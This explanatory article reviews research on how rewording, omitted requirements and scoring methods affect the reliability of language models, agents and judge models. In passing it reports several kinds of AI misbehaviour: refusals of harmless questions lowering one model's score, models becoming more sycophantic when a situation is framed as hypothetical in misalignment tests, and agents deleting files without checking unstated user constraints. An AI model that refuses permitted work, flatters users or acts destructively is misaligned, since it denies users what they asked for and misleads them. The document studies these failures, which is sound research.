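Rewording alone can do far more damage when the output has a strict format. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) had eight open-weight models of roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters sort 4,000 short news items into four categories. Each answer had to be a single JSON object containing the category, a supporting phrase copied from the item and three shorter phrases that pointed to the category. They worded the instructions in four ways, with identical requirements, and ran each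 version three times. The table shows the share of answers from which a program could extract valid JSON.

| Model | Original wording | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7% | 14.8% | 27.8% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6% | 31.2% | 97.9% | 30.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.1% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% |

Mistral-7B's performance barely changed with the wording, while Qwen's collapsed on rewordings 1 and 3 and Llama's on rewordings 1 and 2. A developer who has tested a new wording on one model therefore cannot assume that it will work on another.

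The models mostly interpreted the task correctly. Llama and Qwen usually chose the same category whatever the wording, often in more than 90% of cases. Schmidtová and colleagues found a similar pattern in translation, where errors in the prompt left the translations largely intact but made models add unwanted text.

Maiti and Chowdhury capped answers at 150 tokens, which may have caused some of the broken JSON, because a model that began with an unnecessary introduction could have run out of room before it closed the object. Such an answer would still have broken the instructions, which forbade introductions, but a higher cap might have let some models complete the object. Answers in valid JSON could also be wrong, and no model met all the requirements in more than 58% of its answers under any wording.

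### Newer models

Current models are much more accurate than these, but groups of related prompts still expose failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four prompts. The tasks are elementary, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, or reversing a string of letters. Prompts within a group may differ in their names, clause order or picture. The correct answer can also change, so these are cousin prompts rather than pure rewordings.

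Kelly and colleagues ran each prompt six times and calculated the chance that a model would answer all four prompts in a group correctly four times each. One wrong answer among the 16 fails the group, so a model must be correct both when a prompt is repeated and when it is varied.

| Model | Single answers | One prompt, four times | Four prompts, four times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
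| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers but 29.4 points behind on whole groups. Refusals to answer harmless questions explain 4.4 of those points. Across all models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model failed on every run, and half from prompts it sometimes passed.

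These scores probably understate how well the models would do on everyday text requests. Kelly and colleagues wrote the prompts and kept only those that at least one model from an earlier panel had failed. More than half of the groups include a picture, and misread pictures account for about 73% of the wrong answers. On the text-only groups, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%.

Kelly and colleagues also tested whether failures cluster in the same groups of prompts, and their results show less clustering than those of IFEval++. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a prompt correctly four times. If its failures on the four prompts in a group were independent, it would pass 0.938⁴ = 77.4% of the groups. If they clustered completely, it would pass 93.8%. It passed 80.5%, about a fifth of the way from the lower figure to the higher one. For GPT-5 with three rewordings in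 IFEval++, the same calculation gives 84.6% for independent failures and 95.9% for complete clustering. GPT-5 scored 90.4%, about halfway between the two.

The make-up of the groups could explain this. All ten prompts in an IFEval++ group have the same type of constraint, so a model that struggles to write in capitals will struggle with every prompt in a group that requires them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a new picture can bring a new difficulty, such as one key hiding another in a bunch. For the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on only one prompt.

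Different models often failed the same prompt. In one group of four variants about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant but had little trouble with the other three. That variant was probably harder for models, even though the people who checked it thought it was equivalent to the others. A low score on a group therefore doesn't always mean that a model is erratic.

### Agents

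A misunderstanding can do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot, because later actions build on it. But *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that most studies of agent robustness have varied the prompt template, the tools or the environment rather than the user's instructions.

The studies that do cover wording suggest the problem persists. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that two years of rapid gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, and that much more accurate models were still brittle when prompts were reworded.

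*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compared rewording with other harmless changes. Zhang and Guo gave agents built on ten models about 11,150 variants of 1,530 questions and matched the variants for how severely they altered the text. Paraphrases and synonyms made answers inconsistent more often than reordering, formatting or distractors did. The gap was 19.7 percentage points, or 11.1 without the Qwen models.

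In IFEval++, by contrast, rewording did the least harm. One reason may be that distractors in IFEval++ are additional instructions, which make the task harder, whereas Zhang and Guo class distractors as a change in presentation. Zhang and Guo also count changed answers, and an answer can change without getting worse.

Agents behave differently from run to run even when the wording stays the same. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gave six models the same 19 tasks repeatedly, for 1,140 runs in total, and compared which tools they used, in what order and with what inputs. Of the divergence between runs, 60% began in the first two steps. Tool inputs were 28% less consistent with ambiguous requests than with structured ones. If a researcher rewords a task, runs it once and gets a different result, the new wording may not be the cause.

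Separating the two effects takes many runs. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) altered coding tasks without changing their meaning, not only by rewording them, and ran each condition 20 times. The agents' average success rate fell by 1.25 to 3.65 points, depending on the benchmark and the software that connected the model to its tools. On a single task, though, a change had to be roughly 25 points or more to be distinguishable from chance, and only 14 of 432 comparisons showed a change that large. The losses were concentrated in a few places, with one combination of model and software losing 6.7 points on average and three tasks accounting for about two thirds of that.

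The software around a model can be sensitive to wording too. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested an agent based on Qwen3-235B. Some versions had a gate, which matches each request to a step in a plan and blocks steps that are already done or not yet allowed. When another model reworded the requests, the agent did significantly worse with a gate, but no worse with a plain transcript or a checklist. Almost all the matching errors came from one family of rewrites. The gate's text matcher matched "the major equipment acquisition" to a neighbouring step in the plan instead of "place the main equipment order".

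### Attempts to make models more reliable

Dong and colleagues tried several remedies on IFEval++. The simplest was to tell the model, before the user's prompt, that it was highly skilled at following instructions. This did not help. Giving the model a description of the user to adapt to, such as a finance manager interested in inventory accounting, sometimes made it less reliable, lowering reliable@10 by up to 8.2%.

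**Predicting failure.** If a developer could tell in advance that a prompt would fail, the application could reword it before sending it to the model. Dong and colleagues tested three predictors on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 600 prompts that the model had followed and 600 that it had not for each model. They scored each predictor by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

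| Predictor | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated confidence, from 0 to 9 | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| How predictable the prompt's text is to the model | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| A probe of the model's internal state | 0.757 | 0.759 |

Asking the models how confident they were was almost useless for predicting failures. A probe did much better after training on only 400 examples. It is a simple statistical classifier that reads the model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The internal state therefore contains some information about coming failures that the models did not report when asked. But with an AUROC of 0.76, the probe would wrongly rank a prompt that leads to success as riskier than one that leads to failure about a quarter of the time, which is too often for an application to rely on.

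**Fine-tuning.** Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,623 cousin prompts, paired with responses from Llama-3.3-70B that had passed the grading program. The model's reliable@10 rose from 34.8% to more than 45%. The same amount of training on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses, slightly lowered the score.

This supports training on closely related prompts, but the comparison favours the cousin prompts. They came from the same 541 IFEval requests as the test, and Dong and colleagues removed only those that matched a test prompt exactly. A model could therefore improve by becoming familiar with those requests without becoming more reliable on new ones. The Alpaca responses had also not gone through the grading program. A fairer test would use cousins of requests that were absent from the model's training. Researchers have tried other training methods, but this experiment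 doesn't show which works best.

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they respond, and developers can set how much. More reasoning usually raised reliability on IFEval++, particularly for GPT-5-mini, but made Qwen3-32B less reliable.

Results for newer models are also mixed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, more reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score on whole groups from 35.3% to 67.6% and Gemini 4 Carbon's from 63.1% to 80.5%, but Gemini 4 Neon did not improve. Gains also varied widely by task. Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on a category that includes arithmetic, sorting and strict formatting instructions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on reading pictures. More reasoning is therefore sensible to try for the constraints that IFEval tests, provided the developer measures the result.

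**Sampling with a checker.** The most effective remedy was to generate several responses to each prompt and keep one that passes. If each response has an independent probability *p* of passing, the chance that at least one of *n* passes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.8, a single response passes 80% of the time, but at least one of three passes 99.2% of the time. Given a group of ten such prompts, the model would pass all ten about 11% of the time with one response each, and about 92% of the time if only one of three responses to each prompt has to pass.

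Because a model fails on some prompts almost every time, the actual gains were smaller, but still large. With three responses per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both beat the 71.0% that Llama-3.3-70B scored with one. The gains levelled off at about 12 responses.

These results assume a checker that never makes mistakes. Dong and colleagues counted a prompt as passed if any of its responses satisfied the benchmark's grading program, which has each prompt's requirements built in. An application would first have to infer those requirements from the user's words. A language model can often infer a word limit, and a short program can then count the words. But if the model misreads "around 450" as "at most 450", the program will select responses that meet the wrong requirement.

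For many requests, a developer can't write a program to check the responses, for example when a letter of complaint has to be firm without being rude. A developer can use a judge model instead, but an unreliable judge limits what sampling can achieve. Suppose half of a model's responses are good, and the judge accepts every good response and one in five bad ones. Out of 100 responses, it accepts 50 good ones and 10 bad ones, so only 83% of accepted responses are good. Generating more responses makes the judge more likely to accept at least one, but it doesn't raise that 83%.

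Agents face a further obstacle because many of their actions take effect immediately. An application can write 12 versions of an email and keep the best one, but it has to check a plan to cancel a customer's flight before acting on it. Checking whether a plan is what the customer wanted is usually harder than checking a word count.

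## Is sensitivity to wording a fault in the model or in the scoring?

A model that answers "B" to one wording of a quiz question and "The answer is B" to another has chosen the same option twice. A program that accepts only a bare letter will mark the second answer wrong, and the model will look sensitive to wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity reported by earlier studies comes from scoring of this kind. Their argument has three premises:

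1. Earlier studies typically scored models by matching strings, or by comparing how probable the model found each possible answer.
2. Such scoring rejects correct answers that come in an unexpected form, and the form depends on the prompt.
3. When a judge model grades the meaning of the answer instead, most of the differences between prompts disappear.

They conclude that sensitivity to wording is largely an artifact of evaluation, and that modern models are more robust than researchers had believed.

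### Twelve templates, scored two ways

Hua and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three of their six benchmarks are multiple-choice (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond), and the other three require short free-form answers about stories (NarrativeQA), mathematics (MATH) and facts (SimpleQA).

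The researchers put each question into 12 templates, the fixed text around a question. One multiple-choice template labels the options 1 to 4 and ends with "Response:". Another uses the letters A to D and asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]".

They then compared conventional scoring with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the reference answer and the model's response. For multiple choice, the conventional method takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. For NarrativeQA, it counts the words shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years".

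| Measure | Conventional scoring | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge: standard deviation of accuracy across templates | 0.28 | 0.005 |
| Agreement between rankings of the four open models, ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| The same, OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| The same, GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

The ranking figures are average correlations between pairs of templates, where 1 means both templates give the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Under conventional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 90% with the best template to 25% with the worst, the same as random guessing among four options.

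This result does not require the judge. For MATH, the conventional program recognises equivalent expressions, and rankings were equally stable with the program and the judge (0.96 for both).

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a clear example of how scoring can create sensitivity to wording. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter. As a result, many responses ran past the length limit before giving an answer. Counting those as wrong would have raised wording's share of that variance to 70%.

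The evidence for the second premise is therefore strong, but in the multiple-choice experiments Hua and colleagues changed both the grader and the output being graded. Probability scoring doesn't use written answers, so it can't reject correct ones. These experiments show that a model's written choices can be stable even when the probabilities it assigns to bare options are not.

### A right answer is not the same as a followed instruction

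Several of the 12 templates specify a format, but Hua and colleagues told the judge that only the final selected answer mattered, so a model that ignored the format lost no credit. This scoring makes sense for a science quiz, but not when software has to read the reply.

When a request includes constraints on the form of the output, strict checking measures something the user wants. Models can still score lower on such checks when prompts are reworded, as GPT-5 does on IFEval++. The argument in *Flaw or Artifact?* doesn't apply to these results because its experiments didn't test such constraints.

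The templates also leave the question itself unchanged. For SimpleQA, most of them just add an opening line, such as a request to "showcase your insight". In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o reword the questions themselves. When they averaged the losses from the most harmful rewording on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points, Llama-3.3-70B lost 0.9, and GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. The most harmful word-level changes, such as typos and extra spaces, lowered the eight models' scores by between 6.5 and 9.4 points.

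For most of these models, then, rewording a multiple-choice question does little harm to performance, which supports Hua and colleagues. However, a model wrote the rewordings, and Romanou and colleagues point out that this may make questions easier by standardising their language.

### Stable averages can hide unstable answers

A standard deviation of 0.005 means that Gemma-2's average accuracy hardly changed between templates, but the model may have got different questions right each time.

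Hua and colleagues had three people grade models' answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Gemma-2 answered the multiple-choice questions and GPT-4.1-mini answered the rest. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect across the 12 templates. This share was 88% for SimpleQA, 86% for ARC-Challenge and only 52% for GPQA Diamond.

They present the 73% as evidence of stability, and compared with chance it is. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was about 90%, so if its failures had been independent, it would have answered only about 29% of questions correctly under all 12 templates. But at least one template changed the outcome for more than a quarter of the questions. The 73% also measures consistency rather than reliability, so it can include questions that the model always got wrong.

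These changes largely cancel out in the average, so a researcher comparing two models can often ignore them, but they still matter to a user who asks only one question.

### Separating wording from chance

Some of those changes may come from randomness rather than wording. Hua and colleagues always had the models choose the most likely token, but they report no repeat runs to show how much randomness remained.

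Suppose a model's response to a request passes in 80% of runs with one wording and 50% with another. If each wording is run once, the two results will differ half the time. But two runs of the same wording also differ 32% of the time with the first wording and 50% with the second, or 41% on average. Only the remaining 9 percentage points come from the change of wording.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, use this subtraction to measure how sensitive judge models are to the wording of their instructions:

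Δ = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two runs of the same wording

A negative Δ means that rewording changes verdicts more often than repetition does. If each verdict is either pass or fail, with pass rates *p* and *q* under the two wordings, the expected Δ is −(*p* − *q*)². In the example, this is −0.3² = −0.09.

Because of the square, noise can hide a wording effect. A 30-point difference in pass rates shows up as only 9 points. The results of three judges, each asked to rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, show why both measurements are necessary:

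| Judge | Same wording twice | Two wordings | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.000 | 0.668 | −0.332 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash (one of two set-ups) | 0.630 | 0.628 | −0.002 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.902 | 0.840 | −0.062 |

Llama and DeepSeek changed about a third of their ratings when the wording changed. Llama never changed a rating when the prompt stayed the same, so its changes came from the wording. DeepSeek changed its ratings just as often with identical prompts, even with the randomness setting at zero. That much noise could hide a real effect of wording, so Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about a judge on any task where its ratings for identical prompts match less than 90% of the time.

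Researchers can make the same separation with variances. If *Y* is 1 when a response passes and 0 when it fails, then

Var(*Y*) = *V*(requests) + *V*(wordings) + *V*(repeats).

The first term measures how much the average pass rate differs between requests, and the second measures how much the pass rate differs between wordings of the same request. The third measures the variation that remains when the request and its wording stay fixed, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates by sampling several answers to each question. In the example with pass rates of 80% and 50%, *V*(wordings) is 0.0225 and *V*(repeats) is 0.205, so differences between repeated answers account for 90% of the variation within that request.

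Researchers who run each wording only once can't tell the last two terms apart. Romanou and colleagues report that harmless changes to prompts explain about half the variance for most of their open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They call these shares upper bounds because they ran each prompt only once. The changes also include typos and stray characters, so rewording alone must account for even less.

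This helps to reconcile their figure with Messing's 2.7%. The two studies also measure different things. Romanou and colleagues count every answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right, whereas Messing's figure describes the average score, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out.

The amount of noise also depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10.6% of the variance in originality to repeated sampling from the same model, but 33.7% of the variance in fluency (the number of ideas).

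### Judge models are sensitive to wording too

Switching to a judge may replace one scoring problem with another if the judge's verdict depends on how its instructions are worded. *JudgeSense* covers 25 judges and 880 items, each with two instructions that ask for the same decision. For example, one instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and the other whether it was "accurate", both with a yes-or-no answer.

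| Task | Possible answers | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | −0.181 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | −0.057 |
| Choose the better response | A or B | −0.045 |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | −0.034 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a change of less than 0.02 as unimportant. After they allowed for similarities between judges from the same developer, only the first two effects were clearly larger than that. Much of the effect on coherence came from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to give inconsistent ratings. When they reduced the ratings to high or low, the average effect shrank to −0.074.

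Their benchmark also shows how easily a faulty test can make judges look sensitive to wording. In an earlier version, which they withdrew, one instruction asked whether a response contained errors. "Yes" there meant the opposite of "yes" under the other wordings, so the scoring counted judges that answered both kinds of question correctly as inconsistent.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave five judge models the original instructions and four rewordings for a range of grading tasks, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Agreement was 0.89 across five runs of the same prompt. Across the five wordings, the average of their per-task results is 0.40, although the text of the paper gives 0.24. People who graded answers under the same reworded instructions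 reached 0.80.

The judges ran with almost no randomness in these tests. When Subasic and colleagues raised it to a more ordinary setting, five runs of an identical prompt agreed with a kappa of just 0.39. At some settings, then, repeating a prompt can produce as much disagreement as rewording it.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found substantial noise in pairwise comparisons as well. Two OpenAI judges compared the same pairs of answers 50 times each, with the order of the answers shuffled, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. Switching to an equivalent template changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases, but this test covered only ten questions. The answers were also close in quality by design, so easier comparisons would probably be more stable.

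These findings weaken *Flaw or Artifact?* less than they might seem to. Hua and colleagues kept the judge's instructions the same for all 12 templates, so changes in those instructions could not have affected the comparison. Their judge also only checked whether a short answer matched a reference, which is easier than rating coherence. Its decisions agreed closely with the human graders' (a kappa of 0.92), and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave nearly the same accuracies on ARC-Challenge.

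But Hua and colleagues changed the judge without rewording its instructions, and Subasic and colleagues found that rewording can matter even when the judge has a reference answer. When a judge rated answers to factual questions from 1 to 5, changing its instructions often reordered the four models being tested. GPT-4o ranked from first to third, and a Qwen model from first to fourth. A yes-or-no decision might have been more stable. The judges' overall correlation with human scores, though, barely depended on the wording. The default prompt's correlation was within 0.02 of the best prompt's on all three datasets with public human ratings, which suggests that individual errors again cancelled out.

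### Reworded misalignment tests

Misalignment tests check whether a model behaves in ways its developers don't want, such as lying or flattering the user. A small five-day project in 2026 examined how rewording affects these tests, using 14 models and three evaluations of honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each original prompt, with changes ranging from typos to tone. The researchers ran each original 20 times and each variation four times, to compare the effect of rewording with the usual differences between runs of the same prompt.

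They had expected stronger models to be more stable and deeper changes to have larger effects, but found no clear trend of either kind. On the sycophancy test, variations changed almost every model's score more than repetition did. The evidence for this was weaker on the other two tests.

Presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently made models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones, though a few weak Llama models accounted for much of that pattern. Calling a situation hypothetical arguably changes the request, so the effect is not due to wording alone.

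The project used only two or three starting prompts per evaluation, and many scores were already close to the minimum or maximum, so it could easily have missed a real trend. It also relied on judge models for the scores. The lack of a trend is therefore not evidence that misalignment tests are robust to rewording.

### Why equivalent prompts can give different outputs

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of how wording affects a model. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the hidden states for two equivalent prompts at the same layer, and π(*y* | *h*) the probability that the next token is *y*. A first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line near one point, gives

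log π(*y* | *h*₁) − log π(*y* | *h*₀) ≈ ∇log π(*y* | *h*₀) · (*h*₁ − *h*₀).

The gradient ∇log π describes how steeply the log probability changes as the hidden state moves. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of the right-hand side cannot exceed

‖∇log π(*y* | *h*₀)‖ × ‖*h*₁ − *h*₀‖,

the steepness multiplied by the distance between the two hidden states. If a model mapped equivalent prompts to almost the same point, this bound would be close to zero and the wording could hardly matter.

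Liu and Chu instead found that, in Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. An image classifier they examined for comparison brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. In the language models, typos moved the hidden state further than paraphrases did, which fits the larger losses from typos in *Brittlebench*.

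A high bound allows a large change but doesn't show that one will happen. The straight-line approximation is also most accurate over short distances, and the distances in the late layers are long. To test the cause more directly, Liu and Chu forced the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, and the sensitivity fell. This result is reassuring but not very surprising, because making the states equal removes much of what could make the outputs differ. All the language models they tested were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and some were as old as GPT-2.

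Liu and Chu's account concerns the probability of the next token, not whether the final answer is right. If a new wording lowers the probability of "B" from 0.9 to 0.6, the model will still usually choose "B". They also found that in most of their models the template influenced the raw scores behind these probabilities more than the question did. This could explain why Hua and colleagues found that models looked so unstable under probability scoring while the models' written answers stayed much the same.

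### What each side has established

Hua and colleagues showed that conventional scoring greatly exaggerated sensitivity to wording on several short-answer benchmarks. Rewording the instructions usually changes average accuracy on such questions only slightly, and results from MMLU and *Brittlebench* support this for newer models, except GPT-5 at minimal reasoning. If scores on these questions vary widely between prompts, researchers should first suspect the scoring program.

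Their critics have shown that this conclusion doesn't extend to instruction following in general. Rewording still changes individual answers when the average score stays the same, and it makes models miss constraints that a program can check without ambiguity. Judge models, which follow instructions to grade something, are also sensitive to wording.

The dispute is hardest to settle for open-ended requests that only a judge can grade, because the judge's rating may depend on its own prompt. Measuring the effect of wording there would require running each version of the request several times and grading the responses under several versions of the judge's prompt.

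## Missing information: requests that leave requirements out

When a prompt leaves out a requirement, rather than just rewording it, the model has to guess it. Users often rely on such guesses. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts sent to ChatGPT in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among those that requested a task, the share that did not name the task rose from 37.1% to 52.0%. A user who once had to write "translate this to English" can now often write just "to English". Later messages in a conversation account for part of the rise, because they can build on earlier ones, but the share also rose in opening messages, from 32.4% to 44.6%.

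The prompts came from conversations that users chose to make public, and ChatGPT gained many new users between the two years. The change may therefore reflect a different mix of users more than people changing their habits. That would fit Hicke and Tomlinson's finding that individual users barely change how they write.

Users save effort by leaving out requirements that a model can easily infer. For example, someone who pastes in a broken program probably wants it fixed and doesn't need to say so. An omission becomes a problem when the model could reasonably guess something the user would reject.

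Agents can make such mistakes even when they could find the missing information themselves. "Delete old documents to free up space" doesn't mention current projects or files without a backup, but no reasonable user wants to lose them, and an agent could check before deleting anything. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 scenarios of this kind in a simulated environment. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every unstated requirement in only 48.3% of the scenarios. During development, the researchers had discarded scenarios that all the leading models passed, so the success rate on everyday requests is probably higher.

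### What models do without being asked

A missing requirement matters more in a developer's prompt than in a chatbot user's request, because the user can ask again after a bad answer, while the developer's prompt has to work for everyone who uses the application. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel assistant whose prompt covers the task and the tone and rules out bookings, but doesn't mention visas. When a user asks for a week in China in July, the model may plan a route from Beijing to Shanghai without saying that the user needs a visa, and a user who arrives without one will be turned away at the border.

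Researchers tested how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for travel advice, product descriptions and code explanations. Some came from prompts that developers had published. A model suggested the others, and people selected the ones they thought important. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task, and a short program or a judge model checked the outputs against all 20. In a sample of the judge model's verdicts, 95.6% agreed with a person's.

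The three models tested, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, met a requirement 22.6 percentage points less often on average when the prompt didn't state it. Even so, in 41.1% of cases they met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of their outputs, and they met many of the other unstated requirements some of the time. For health advice and lesson plans, which Yang and colleagues tested separately, models met unstated requirements this consistently in 25.1% of cases.

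Models were best at guessing unstated requirements about format, such as opening with a summary. They met these almost without fail in 70.7% of cases. The figure was only 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply to some inputs but not others, such as warning about the weather. It was 65.2% for requirements taken from developers' own prompts. Developers were thus specifying many things the models would have done anyway, but few conditional requirements, which models tend to miss.

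### Defaults that change between versions

When a prompt leaves something open, the model follows its default, and defaults are less stable than responses to explicit instructions. When Yang and colleagues changed which other requirements a prompt stated, accuracy on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much as accuracy on stated ones. Some of the variation in accuracy on stated requirements came from conflicts between them. Without the conflicting ones, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for stated requirements and 7 to 8 points for unstated ones.

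Model updates had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues compared three 2024 versions of GPT-4o and three versions of Llama-3-70B. Most updates left behaviour unchanged or improved it, but accuracy fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August version of GPT-4o, for instance, was 48% less likely than the May version to write product descriptions that readers could skim.

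These models are old, but the companies that make newer ones describe the same problem. When Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4.7 model, it warned that prompts written for earlier models could give unexpected results, because the new model took instructions literally while earlier ones had interpreted them loosely or skipped parts. This is a problem for users who spell out less and less of what they want. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a user who writes "can you suggest some changes" will sometimes get only suggestions, even if they wanted the changes made.

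Instructions that developers added to correct an old default can also cause problems after a model update. Many prompts contain rules against headings and bullet points because earlier models used too many. Claude Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting, and Anthropic warns that such rules can now suppress structure the text needs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", because GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default than earlier models. The guides show that defaults still shift, but they give no measurements of these changes and don't show how often applications break as a result.

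Developers usually discover a missing requirement when they notice a bad output, and this can take a lot of reading. Suppose the requirement applies to a share *a* of inputs, the model violates it in a share *v* of those, and the developer notices a violation with probability *d*. To discover the requirement with probability *s*, the developer has to inspect

*N* = log(1 − *s*) / log(1 − *a* × *v* × *d*)

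outputs. If one in five users is travelling abroad, the model forgets the visa half the time and the developer always notices, a 95% chance of discovery takes 29 outputs. If the developer notices only half of the violations, it takes 59. Every update to the model may make it necessary to start again.

Running a prompt several times and checking whether the outputs disagree is not a reliable way to detect missing requirements. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that for at least half of a set of incomplete coding tasks, all ten of a model's attempts were equivalent, so comparing them gave no sign that the task was incomplete.

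### Why stating everything doesn't solve the problem

Writing down every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. When a prompt stated only one, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 79.7%. Some of the requirements interfered with each other. For example, asking for an explanation that a beginner could follow made models less likely to describe how the code handles errors. But accuracy also fell sharply on requirements with no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's accuracy on the requirement to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points.

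This drop alone doesn't prove that shorter prompts are better. A model given only one of the 20 requirements meets that one but falls back on its defaults for the other 19, so the long prompt may still produce better output overall. A fair comparison has to count all 20 requirements, including any the prompt omits. Yang and colleagues did this when they tested methods for improving prompts automatically.

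The experiments started with prompts that stated 19 requirements and used Llama-3.3-70B, which had performed worst on long prompts. Two existing tools gave mixed results. OpenAI's prompt optimiser rewrites a prompt without running it. COPRO has a model propose new versions, runs them on examples and keeps the one that a judge scores highest. The judge grades each output from 1 to 10 on how well it follows the prompt overall, so the grade may not reflect that a particular requirement is missing.

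Yang and colleagues made a requirements-aware version of COPRO, called COPRO-R, by replacing that grade with the share of all 20 requirements that the outputs met. COPRO-R tended to group related requirements and order them more logically, and it occasionally dropped one.

They also built a second optimiser, which decides only which requirements to state:

1. Treat each requirement as a switch, where 1 means the prompt states it and 0 means it doesn't. A list of settings *r* = (*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) then describes a prompt.
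2. Write the prompt that *r* describes and run it on a set of 30 training examples.
3. Check the outputs against every requirement, including those switched off. The average accuracy is the prompt's score, *f*(*r*).
4. Use the scores so far to choose a promising new combination. Nineteen switches allow 2¹⁹ = 524,288 prompts, far too many to try, so a Bayesian search algorithm estimates which settings tend to go with high scores.
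5. Repeat until the budget of nine prompts runs out, then keep the prompt with the highest score.

The table shows the share of requirements that outputs met on new examples.

| Prompt | Code explanation | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 19 requirements | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| OpenAI's optimiser | 77.4% | 79.8% | 84.5% |
| COPRO | 80.4% | 78.5% | 86.8% |
| COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |
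| Bayesian optimiser | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% |

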